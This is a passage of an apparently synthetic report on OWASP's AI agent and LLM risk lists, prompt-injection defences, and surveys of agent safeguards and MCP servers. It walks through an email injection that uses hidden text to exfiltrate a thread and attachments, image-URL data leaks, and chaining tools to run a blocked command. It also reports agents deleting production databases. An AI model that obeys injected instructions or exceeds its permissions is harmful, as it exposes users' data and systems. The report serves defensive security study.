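Veracode (2025) said that new regulations in 2024, including the Act, had contributed to a five-year rise in the share of applications passing its OWASP test. The Act entered into force less than three months before that announcement and almost three years before its main requirements apply. Companies may prepare early, but the Act can't have caused improvements from years before it existed. Changes in measurement probably account for most of the reported rise.

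### Pressure and paperwork

Ryan's interviewees agreed that standards and laws make senior managers more likely to pay for software security. One compared insecure software to warehouses without fire escapes, saying that owners built the escapes once regulation and insurance made it too expensive not to. Insecure code has often cost the companies that ship it little, because customers bear much of the harm. If that is right, better checklists won't change much until those companies' incentives change.

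The objection is that companies will buy the cheapest proof of compliance. One of Ryan's interviewees said it was too easy to write bad code that "ticked all the boxes" of a secure coding policy. Another described an organisation with careful, audited safeguards for sensitive customer data. At top management's request, staff also kept a secret spreadsheet of the same data on the network because it was easier to use. An auditor who checked only the official system would have missed the spreadsheet.

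Assal, Morkonda and colleagues make a related argument from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation which predicts that people do better work when they value a task themselves than when they act under pressure. The researchers think their interviews fit this prediction, but they didn't measure the security of anyone's code. The two kinds of motivation can work together. One of Ryan's interviewees pointed out that developers who already care about security can use a compliance requirement as a good argument for more time and money.

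| Scheme | Who checks compliance | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Outside assessors for the largest businesses, self-assessment for many others | Fines or loss of card payments |
| US attestations, 2024 to early 2026 | Usually nobody | Lost sales, or prosecution for false statements |
| Secure by Design pledge | Nobody | Embarrassment |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer for most products, with powers for authorities to investigate | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |

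These cases support the claim that pressure increases adoption. Companies sign forms and obtain certificates when they need them to make a sale or accept payments. Hundreds signed the pledge without that need, which suggests that a public promise with no audit is also easy to adopt. None of the four cases gives good evidence that the resulting software had fewer vulnerabilities, and Heartland shows that a certified company can still have serious security flaws.

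The interviews suggest that pressure works better when someone examines the software. One developer told Assal and Chiasson that the team did security testing only because it expected outside auditors to try to break into the product. One of Ryan's interviewees learned to store passwords properly during a compulsory audit, because the expert who reviewed the code was willing to explain the problems. A third developer's company had made secure coding part of his annual goals and praised him for thinking about it. But when Ryan asked whether he used a written checklist, the developer asked where he could find help getting started.

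These three anecdotes fit the surgical checklist's disappointing results in Ontario, where hospitals reported on their own use, though they can't establish a rule. They also suggest that buyers should ask for a penetration test by someone they choose. A supplier can sign a statement that it tests for SQL injection without changing anything, whereas a penetration test could reveal the flaw. Such tests cost more and still miss things, so they make most sense for products that could do serious damage.

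The Cyber Resilience Act may allow a better test of legal pressure. Researchers could compare covered products with similar software that is exempt, such as many services that run entirely online, before and after December 2027. They would need to start running the same tests on both groups now. Counts of reported vulnerabilities would be misleading because they will rise with the new reporting duties. Comparing European customers with American ones would miss much of the effect, because manufacturers that sell the same product worldwide will probably improve it everywhere.

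## What the new frameworks for AI agents ask developers to do

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Like the web list, it describes risks and recommends defences. Most of the ten risks exist because an agent reads text from many sources and then acts with someone's permissions.

The table describes the ten items in plain words, based mainly on the slides of John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work (Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*). The last column shows what can do most to prevent each one: a tool that inspects the agent's code and settings, a platform that builds in the protection by default, or human judgement. This grouping is the report's, not OWASP's, and several items could go in more than one group.

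| Item | What goes wrong | Mostly handled by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Text in an email, document or web page changes what the agent is trying to do | Judgement |
| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully, for example by deleting valid records as "old" | Judgement |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or picks up more access than its task needs | Tool |
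| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component, such as a tool or model, is malicious or has been tampered with | Tool |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or downloads harmful code and runs it | Platform |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information that the agent stores and relies on later | Judgement |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other | Platform |
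| 8. Cascading Failures | One agent's mistake spreads through other agents that trust it | Platform |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | Judgement |
| 10. Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting, sometimes hiding what it did | Judgement |

A tool can check whether every package has a fixed version number, or whether the agent's settings contain a password. A platform can run generated code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), sign messages between agents and cap how many actions an agent takes per minute. The other five items resemble broken access control on the web. A platform can keep one user's stored memories separate from another's, but it can't check whether a memory is true. Someone also has to decide which deletions need approval.

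LatticeFlow, which sells AI assessments, broke OWASP's list into 41 controls in *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* and wrote automatic checks for agents built on one Anthropic platform. Nineteen of the controls have at least one check, including all three for code execution but none of the four for messages between agents.

Some of these checks prove little. One looks for an instruction telling the agent to treat inputs as untrusted, but the agent may not obey it. Another confirms that a person must approve every action the operator has labelled high-risk, so the result depends on the operator's labels. A third always fails because the platform gives developers no way to add the protection, and only Anthropic could fix that.

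### Who chose the ten risks

OWASP (2025) says that its list of agent risks took more than a year and drew on over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe a public draft, thousands of comments and a board of 11 outside experts. They don't mention a formula or dataset behind the ranking, whereas OWASP chose most of the risks on its current list for web applications using tests of millions of applications. The agent ranking is best read as expert opinion, which is reasonable for products this new.

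They call the risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters" and name an incident for six of the ten. But four of those incidents were demonstrations by security researchers, which show that an attack can work but not how often anyone uses it: EchoLeak, which extracted data from Microsoft's Copilot, and attacks on a GitHub connector, AutoGPT and Gemini's memory. The other two happened outside security research. Someone slipped destructive instructions into Amazon's Q coding assistant, and an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production database.

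Nobody appears to have counted how many contributors work for companies that sell remedies, but at least three of the nine core team members named in Sotiropoulos's slides have worked for one. Keren Katz was at the security company Tenable. Evgeniy Kokuykin runs a company that builds protective filters for AI systems, according to CyberRisk Alliance's *Evgeniy Kokuykin*. Rock Lambros had his own consultancy when the list came out and was at Zenity, which sells agent security, by May 2026. Six of the 11 experts on the review board worked for Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Oracle or Zenity, all of which sell agent platforms, security products or both.

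The head of NeuralTrust, a security company, told OWASP (2026) that the company was proud to sponsor the agent list and contribute to it. But not everyone involved has something to sell. The board included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and OWASP's *Core Team Member* page for the wider project lists staff of Salesforce and the health insurer UnitedHealth Group.

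Companies that sell defences see many attacks, so excluding them would have made the list worse. Their conflict of interest is more likely to affect the remedies than the risks. Sotiropoulos's summary of the main remedies starts with "intent firewalls" and prompt filtering, which such companies sell. It then recommends narrow permissions and approval for individual actions, which a developer can often add without buying anything.

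### Votes and incidents in the 2026 LLM list

OWASP also has a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots and most agents. The project began in May 2023, according to IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’* (2025). The August 2026 edition was the first to combine practitioners' votes with a large body of incident data.

ReversingLabs reports that the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote still counted for three-quarters of the result, because the project's leaders didn't want one unusual year of data to outweigh it.

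Prompt injection came first again, although the report says it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. This can happen when votes count for much more than incidents. Suppose each risk gets one score from 0 to 1 for votes and another for incidents, and votes make up 75% of the total. A risk with a perfect vote and no incidents scores 0.75. The risk with the most incidents would need two-thirds of the maximum vote to match it.

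OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes the gap to teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but incident counts can't confirm it, because they would also be low if practitioners had overestimated the danger. Classification could also explain part of the gap. When a hidden instruction makes an assistant leak a file, one person might record it as prompt injection and another as sensitive information disclosure, the second risk on the list.

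Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth to third in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to a browser or database without checking it, which can cause cross-site scripting or SQL injection. Web frameworks already have safe defaults against both flaws.

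### A standard for stopping actions

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant for the companies that build agent platforms as well as for the developers who use them. It defines how platforms provide "hooks" and how safety policies can work through them.

A hook is a point where the platform pauses the agent and sends its proposed action to a separate program. If an agent tries to delete a file, the program receives the tool's name and the file's location, and then allows the deletion, refuses it or refers it to a person. The decision doesn't depend on whether the model follows its instructions. With a common standard, a company could write a policy once and apply it to agents on several platforms.

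Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a member of the OWASP review board, reports that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's production database in nine seconds and could list the safety rules it had broken. It also reports that six coding agent platforms, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, already have hooks.

Hooks alone don't make an agent safe, because someone still has to write the policies. If a platform ships with hooks but no policies, the protection is optional, and developers have to remember to add it. To make the protection a safe default, the platform would have to ship with a sensible policy, such as having the agent ask before deleting anything.

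The standard is also very new. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* dates its launch to May 2026 and names Lambros and Michael Bargury, both of Zenity, among its coordinators. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification, with the same initials and much the same purpose. If some platforms adopt one and some the other, companies may have to write their policies twice.

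### Other voluntary frameworks

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives for AI systems in general. Companies can assess themselves against it and publish their answers in a public registry, and some have. A published self-assessment is evidence that a company has adopted the matrix, but not that it follows the controls. The Alliance also published MAESTRO, a method by Ken Huang for finding threats to agents in seven layers, from the model to the surrounding network of other agents. Working professionals wrote most of this material, so it counts as practitioner-written.

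In July 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI, which took over Cisco's CodeGuard rules, published principles that agents should remain under human control, have firm limits on what they can do and leave records that people can check. Practitioners wrote these principles too, but many of them work for members such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They can change the platforms that other developers use, which OWASP's volunteers usually can't. They also have a reason not to recommend changes that would be expensive for their employers.

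Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. Organisations that follow it limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deployment, name the people responsible and choose the points at which a person must approve an action. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued guidance in May 2026. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises their advice as starting with low-risk tasks, restricting access and expecting unexpected behaviour. Government agencies wrote both documents, with comments from industry on Singapore's, so neither is practitioner-written in this report's sense.

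These documents agree on the basics, but they aren't independent. Huang contributed to the OWASP agent list. Matt Saner of Amazon was on its review board and on the Coalition's board. Sotiropoulos wrote the guide to implementing the British government's AI security code. When the same people help write several frameworks, agreement between those frameworks is weaker evidence that the advice is right.

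Most evidence of uptake comes from the publishers. OWASP says people downloaded the 2026 LLM list more than 10,000 times in two days, though downloads only show interest. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that Microsoft and NVIDIA cite OWASP's agent guidance and that GoDaddy has put OWASP's proposal for naming agents into use. If platform companies build the advice into their products, it could reach developers who never read it.

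### A hidden instruction in an email

Sotiropoulos illustrates the first risk on the list with a variant of EchoLeak. An employee asks an email assistant to summarise a thread with a supplier. An attacker has sent the thread a message containing hidden instructions, perhaps in white on a white background, to reply with the whole conversation and the earlier attachments.

The employee asks only for a summary. The assistant puts the whole thread into the model's input, including the text the employee can't see. The model treats the hidden text as part of its task and proposes a reply with the files attached. The mail server accepts the reply because the assistant is using the employee's account.

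OWASP advises developers to treat everything the assistant reads as untrusted, give the assistant only the access it needs, require approval for high-impact actions and keep records. The developer could start by limiting permissions. Microsoft's mail service has separate permissions for reading (`Mail.Read`) and sending (`Mail.Send`), and a summary needs only `Mail.Read`. Since that permission can open the whole mailbox, the developer's own code should fetch the thread and give the model only that thread. If the product also answers emails, a separate part of it can have permission to send.

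These changes would stop the attack in the example but not the real EchoLeak. The researchers who found EchoLeak got Copilot to include an image's web address in its answer, with private data in the address. The user's software then contacted that address to load the image, which sent the data out without an email. The developer therefore also has to stop the assistant's answers from loading anything from outside addresses. Not every developer who reads a checklist item like "remove unnecessary tools" would think of images.

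An assistant that does send email needs an approval step. One tempting rule is to allow replies to anyone already in the thread, but in this example the attacker is in the thread. A better policy, which a hook could enforce, would be:

```
if the assistant has read a message from outside the company
and it wants to send anything outside the company:
    show the user the recipients and attachments, and ask
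```

The approval screen should show the recipients and file names exactly as they appear in the proposed email. If the assistant writes its own explanation, the hidden text can influence that too, and the employee might see "sending the supplier the documents they requested".

Too many requests would make approval useless. An assistant that asks for approval 40 times a day makes 10,000 requests in a working year of 250 days. If one of those requests is an attack, the employee has to notice it among thousands of harmless ones. Asking only about attachments for new outside contacts might reduce the requests to one or two a day, but would miss an attack from a supplier's hijacked account. A published list can't settle that trade-off for every company.

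The developer should log the employee's request, the messages the assistant had read, the exact action it proposed, and the rule or person that allowed it, not just that the employee's account sent an email at 10:14. An investigator could then find the malicious message and search for copies in other mailboxes. Logging wouldn't prevent the first theft, and the log would contain private information that needs protection.

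Even with all these changes, the hidden text could alter the summary. It might make the assistant report that the supplier has a new bank account. The assistant would need no extra permission to do this, and the employee might then pay the attacker.

### Is there an equivalent of the parameterized query?

SQL injection has a dependable fix because a database can set the structure of a command before it receives the visitor's text. A language model has no such step, and it generates its response from a single sequence of text that contains both the developer's instructions and the attacker's email. Developers can put markers around the email, and companies can train models to ignore instructions inside the markers, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made this argument in *Prompt injection is not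 SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) and warned that the problem may never have a complete fix.

Training has helped a lot. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that test attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5. That rate would be low for ordinary mistakes, but it is high for a security barrier because an attacker can try the same attack on thousands of people.

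Filters and other added defences can look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, attackers had success rates near zero against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A product that blocks a fixed set of known attacks may therefore do badly against an attacker who has studied it.

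The published design that comes closest to a parameterized query is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). One of its authors is Christoph Kern, who also wrote *Safe Coding*. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the supplier thread and wants it sent to a manager. One model sees only this request and writes a short program:

```
thread  = get_thread("supplier")
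summary = summarise(thread)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

A second model reads the thread and writes the summary, but it has no tools. The hidden instruction can change the words of the summary but can't add a step or another recipient, because the program fixed both before either model saw the email. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every action, so it could refuse to send a confidential attachment outside the company.

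On AgentDojo, a set of realistic tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL typically used almost three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. Newer models may complete more tasks, but the design doesn't suit requests like "Do what my manager asks in this email", because the steps are in the email and CaMeL can't write them into a fixed program in advance.

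Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies, whereas parameterized queries don't need any. Neither method guarantees that the data is true. A visitor can type a false name into a website that uses parameterized queries, just as an attacker can put a false account number in an email. False data matters more for an assistant, because people rely on its summaries to make decisions.

Simpler designs give up more functionality. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes six. In the most restrictive, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. A customer service agent built this way could open the refund form or show the delivery page without being redirected by text on either one, but it couldn't use the delivery page to explain why a parcel was late.

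The web analogy therefore works fairly well for agents with narrow jobs, because their developers can set the steps in advance and lose little. It works badly for general assistants, which people buy partly because they can read a document and do what it says. OWASP advises developers of these assistants to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model and to limit the damage. That advice is sound, but it is closer to limiting what a hacked website can reach than to preventing SQL injection.

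### Fast revisions and shared foundations

OWASP has published eight editions of its web Top 10 in 22 years. Its LLM list has had three main editions since August 2023, and OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) replaced the first edition of its guide for agent builders after about 16 months. Frequent revision keeps the advice relevant but creates work for teams and customers who refer to the lists. If a contract cites item 6 of the LLM list, that item is excessive agency in the 2025 edition and unbounded consumption, or runaway use of computing resources, in the 2026 edition. Names also vary, as OWASP's announcement of the agent list mentioned "Agent Behavior Hijacking", while the list itself has "Agent Goal Hijack".

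Researchers will struggle to keep up with revisions to the agent list. Braz and colleagues published their experiment in 2022 using a checklist from 2017, and little had changed in between, but OWASP could easily replace the agent list before a year-long trial of it ends. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing recommendations that recur across editions, such as narrow permissions and approval for risky actions, instead of a particular edition.

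Many agents now use models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A safe default in one of these models or in MCP could protect thousands of products at once. The websites of 2003 were harder to protect this way because their developers used many languages and often wrote their own security code.

So far, the protocol leaves much of this to developers. The November 2025 version recommends, but doesn't require, that a person be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, and it makes checks on who may connect optional. Sotiropoulos's slides describe the protocols for connecting agents as nearly universally adopted, but the registries that record agents' identities as weakly implemented.

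Sharing also spreads mistakes, as when one change to Google's Closure library left Google Search vulnerable. A single update from a model supplier can improve or worsen how thousands of agents respond to hidden instructions. Developers who tested their agent against the OWASP list in March may be running it on a different model in June, so they would need to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. A model update would not change permissions and approval rules set outside the model.

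## What AI agents on the market ship with

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of the protections in commercial AI agents. It records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used products, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio. To qualify, an agent had to handle general tasks, be usable without programming and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. The researchers read documentation, websites and company policies and tried some demonstrations, but they did not test whether any protection worked.

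Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%). In the other 37 fields, they found none for 92 of 1,110 entries (8%). Developers evidently publish much more about what their agents can do than about how they make the agents safe.

| What the developer documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A security certificate or other compliance standard | 25 |
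| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| An AI safety framework | 15 |
| Sandboxing | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Any information about testing by outsiders | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |

Even some of these low figures are overstated. Of the seven agents with information about outside testing, Staufer and colleagues count only three (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex) as having documented third-party tests. They don't explain the difference, but one example may be HubSpot, which hired a company to try to break into its Breeze agents and published neither the method nor the results.

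Four agents that can run without supervision had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once, but not individual ones.

Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Companies that sell tools for building agents often leave protection to the customer, as an optional module. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) similarly states that developers often delegate security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks.

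### Missing documents and missing protections

Agents may have protections that their developers haven't documented. A company may keep its defences secret so that attackers can't study them, and firms that sell to businesses often share test results with customers under a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The count of nine agents with documented sandboxing is therefore a minimum for how many have it.

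A documented protection may also do less than it seems. For example, HubSpot's Breeze asks for approval by default, but agents that start automatically, such as when a customer record changes, can act without approval.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented example to show how much evidence it takes to check even a simple promise. A law firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's settings include an approval step, but they can't show whether it was followed. The agent's log shows that an employee confirmed one email to a journalist. However, the firm's policy requires a separate permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and the server that issues permissions has no record of one. The email therefore broke the policy, even though the settings and the log suggested that the approval step had worked.

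To settle the claim, an auditor needs the agent's log, the permission server's log and the mail system's record of every email delivered, because the agent may have sent emails it didn't log. Almost none of this would be public for a commercial product, so a survey of documents like the Index can measure disclosure much better than safety.

### A baseline for OWASP's agent list

Staufer and colleagues stopped collecting information on 31 December 2025, 22 days after OWASP published its agent list. Few companies could have read the list, changed a product and updated the documentation in that time, particularly over Christmas. The Index therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the list works, but it is a useful baseline.

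Nobody appears to have published a later edition of the AI Agent Index yet to compare with this one. The 2024 edition can't be used to show an earlier trend because it used different rules for choosing agents and, according to the Index's *Further Details* page, only nine fields stayed the same.

The closest thing to a follow-up is *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which examined the code, settings and tests of 157 open-source agents. Each agent had at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users) on GitHub in May 2026. At least 143 (91%) had some form of approval or authorisation control, and at least 107 (68%) had sandboxing.

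The sandboxing figure is 30% in the Index and 68% in Dai and colleagues' study, five months after OWASP published its list, but the two could differ this much without any change in the products. The Index covers mostly closed commercial products and counts what their makers disclose, while Dai and colleagues read source code, which shows protections even if nobody advertises them. Many of their projects are also coding agents, for which sandboxing is common.

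Dai and colleagues did not check whether the protections worked either. They found that many projects applied them unevenly. For example, an agent may be able to delete a file through a file tool, a command line or a plug-in. If the developer adds an approval step to only one of these, the project has an approval control, but the agent can still delete the file through the other two without asking.

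Although 95 projects had some security or safety tests, only eight (5%) tested for prompt injection or similar attacks. In 45 projects, the reviewers saw a possible route from untrusted text, such as a web page, to a sensitive action. At least 37 of them had no tests for these attacks.

Researchers could get the missing before-and-after comparison from these repositories, because GitHub keeps old versions of the code. They could apply the same review to each project as it stood in November 2025 and a year later, then check whether projects that mention OWASP's list added more of its recommended protections than the others. Careful teams would still be more likely to mention the list, but the older versions would show how careful they had been before it existed.

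### What business buyers ask for

Twenty-five of the 30 agents had a documented compliance standard, but only 15 had an AI safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The most familiar compliance standards are SOC 2, in which an auditor reports on how a company protects customers' data, and ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security.

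The simplest explanation is that business customers ask for these certificates. A purchasing department can require a SOC 2 report more easily than a safety framework, because each company writes its own framework.

But the difference doesn't prove that buyers care less about AI safety. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are much older than AI agents, and companies like Salesforce and SAP needed them for other products. Safety frameworks also mainly concern the companies that train the most powerful models, and most agents on the list run on someone else's model. A firm that builds on Claude may reasonably think Anthropic's framework covers the model.

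The certificates cover little of what is new about agents. An auditor may check who can log in to the servers and whether the company encrypts its backups. Those checks are useful, but they wouldn't show whether hidden text in an email can make the agent forward a customer's files. The business products in the Index had the most gaps in their safety documentation, so certificates don't seem to have led their makers to publish tests of the agents themselves. If buyers asked for a prompt-injection test on the same purchasing form, sellers would have a similar reason to supply one.

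### Scans of MCP servers

Researchers have tested agents much less thoroughly than the connectors that give them their tools. Most of these connectors are MCP servers, small programs that let an agent search a database, read files or run commands through the Model Context Protocol. In 2025, Hasan and colleagues ran automatic checks on 1,899 open-source servers. They found ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers, and 5.5% had suspicious tool descriptions, which could mislead an agent.

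In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, tested live servers instead of source code. In July 2026, he found 640 working MCP servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them. He reported 68 vulnerabilities, so at most 16% of the tested servers had one he considered worth reporting. He checked the more serious findings by hand but gives no overall false-alarm rate.

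One of the flaws allowed SQL injection, an old web attack, on a server that searched a collection of documents. The server was a type of product that didn't exist until November 2024.

Padilla reports that 380 of the 414 servers (92%) lacked OAuth, a standard way of controlling who may connect. He calls these servers unauthenticated at one point, but some used another method, such as a secret key. He gives the number of servers whose tools needed no credentials at all for only one scan, where it was 106 of 464 (23%). The extent of the problem lies somewhere between the two figures, because some of the keys were empty or easy to guess. However, a server that only searches public documents may not need a login.

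Padilla blames the defaults more than the developers. The protocol's designers first intended servers to run on the user's own computer, where outsiders couldn't reach them. Developers can now put a server online with a few commands, and the usual setup doesn't add a login. He recommends requiring a login unless the developer turns it off. Many of these developers seem to be experimenting, since about 42% of the servers in one scan had disappeared three days later. So if Padilla is right, changing the setup tool would protect more servers than another warning about authentication.

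*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined far more servers, but only their source code. Its tool, SCAN-MCP, uses language models and conventional program analysis to look for flaws, including those that appear only when an agent uses several tools in a row. Suppose a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deleting files. An attacker can have the first tool save the forbidden command in a file and the second tool run that file. A developer who checked each tool separately against a checklist could miss this.

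SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports about 10,121 servers. To find out how many were right, the researchers took a sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported attack in an isolated environment. They ran other tools on the same servers:

| Tool | Reports | Confirmed | False or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which looks for known patterns | 141 | 27 | 81% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 63% |
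| A language model on its own | 126 | 64 | 49% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 17% |

A Cisco scanner made only two reports, both wrong. The researchers were judging their own tool as well as its rivals, and they don't say whether the people confirming the attacks knew which tool had reported them. Still, the gap is wide, and reproducing an attack leaves less room for opinion than reading code does.

The sample differs from the full set of 27,123 reports, so we can't apply its 83% accuracy to all of them and conclude that these servers have about 22,000 vulnerabilities. SCAN-MCP made 2.7 reports per server overall but only 1.5 per server in the sample. Servers with at least 50 tools produced almost a third of all multi-tool reports but none of those in the sample, so SCAN-MCP's accuracy on large servers is unknown.

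Some confirmed flaws are also debatable. For example, a server that runs any command it receives may be working exactly as its author intended. The maker of a popular browser tool first told Zha and colleagues that their finding was outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, the maker fixed the problem by changing how the tool handled uploads.

Scanners miss flaws too. Tencent's tool found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP had not reported. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers built 120 malicious servers, and the scanner mcp-scan detected four of them.

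The official records contain far fewer vulnerabilities. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records that might concern MCP and confirmed 24 by February 2026, most of them critical or high in severity. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, also from public reports. Padilla alone filed 68 reports in about ten weeks. As with the open-source packages that Zahan and colleagues studied, the number of known vulnerabilities depends heavily on how many people look for them.

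### Scans of agent skills

A skill is a downloadable folder of written instructions that an agent follows to do a task, such as filling in a tax form. Some skills also include programs that the agent can run. Anyone can publish a skill, and a malicious one could include instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an early scan, covered 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability, and skills that included programs were more likely to have one. Only 5.2% had high-severity problems. The scan left out 7,353 skills that their owners or the platforms had already deleted. If platforms had deleted some of those for being malicious, the rate before the deletions was higher.

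Snyk, which sells a scanner for agent skills, checked 3,984 skills. It reported critical flaws in 13.4% of them and at least one security flaw of any severity in about 37%.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, give good reasons to distrust such rates. They collected 238,180 skills and compared the scanners that marketplaces use. The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners had checked the same 27,111 skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of these, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

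The researchers then took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill and looked at the software project around it. A skill that reads passwords looks suspicious on its own but makes sense as part of a password manager. After this check, only 15 cases (0.5%) still looked suspicious.

That figure is probably too reassuring. A language model made the judgement from short extracts of each project, and an attacker can write a convincing project description. Two people also reviewed 18 of the projects by hand and found all of them harmless, but a random sample of 18 would give that result 15% of the time even if 10% of the projects were malicious (0.9¹⁸). The check looked for malicious intent, so a skill with a serious but unintentional bug would pass. The check also left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest share of flagged skills, because its skills had no surrounding project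 to inspect.

Some of Holzbauer and colleagues' findings don't depend on how a scanner classifies a skill. They found 12 working passwords or access keys in published skills, and 121 skills whose marketplace listings pointed to abandoned GitHub addresses. An attacker could have registered those addresses and replaced the skills with malicious ones. ClawHub reduces this risk by keeping its own copy of every skill, which protects users even if a skill's author doesn't know about the problem.

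### Flaw rates and the use of guidance

None of these scans compared developers who used security guidance with those who didn't, and nobody else appears to have made that comparison for agent products. The closest evidence is still the test of an OWASP-based instruction in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. That test covered ordinary web applications and counted scanner findings, not confirmed flaws.

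Many of the problems the scans found are old. When SCAN-MCP sorted its reports into categories from OWASP's web list, 34% fell under broken access control and 32% under injection. Advice on both had been available for two decades. The servers' developers may never have read it, may have ignored it or may have left the code to an AI model. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that only 1.4% of MCP repositories focused on security.

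A researcher could measure the effect of guidance by asking the owners of several hundred servers what guidance they had used, then testing every server the same way. The results would depend heavily on the testing tool. With a scanner that is wrong 81% of the time, false alarms could account for most of the measured difference between two groups. They could also hide a real improvement. Suppose guidance halves the real flaws from 20 to 10 per hundred servers, but the scanner also raises 80 false alarms per hundred servers in both groups. The total would fall only from 100 to 90, so a 50% improvement would look like 10%.

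Incidents are another possible measure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts 451 records of agent failures by the items on OWASP's agent list. Researchers could eventually use it to see whether some kinds of failure become rarer. But the registry includes both researchers' demonstrations and real accidents, and it can't show how many agents ran without an incident. The paper uses OWASP's categories as an index and warns against reading them as an estimate of risk.

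### What developers say and what makes them change a product

Surveys of people who work with agents have mostly asked about adoption and everyday practice, not about OWASP. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,993 companies in mid-2025. Staufer and colleagues report that 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, surveyed about 1,300 people in late 2025. About nine in ten respondents said they could trace what their agents did, but only about half said they tested them on prepared examples. LangChain's customers were probably more likely to answer, so the real figures may be lower.

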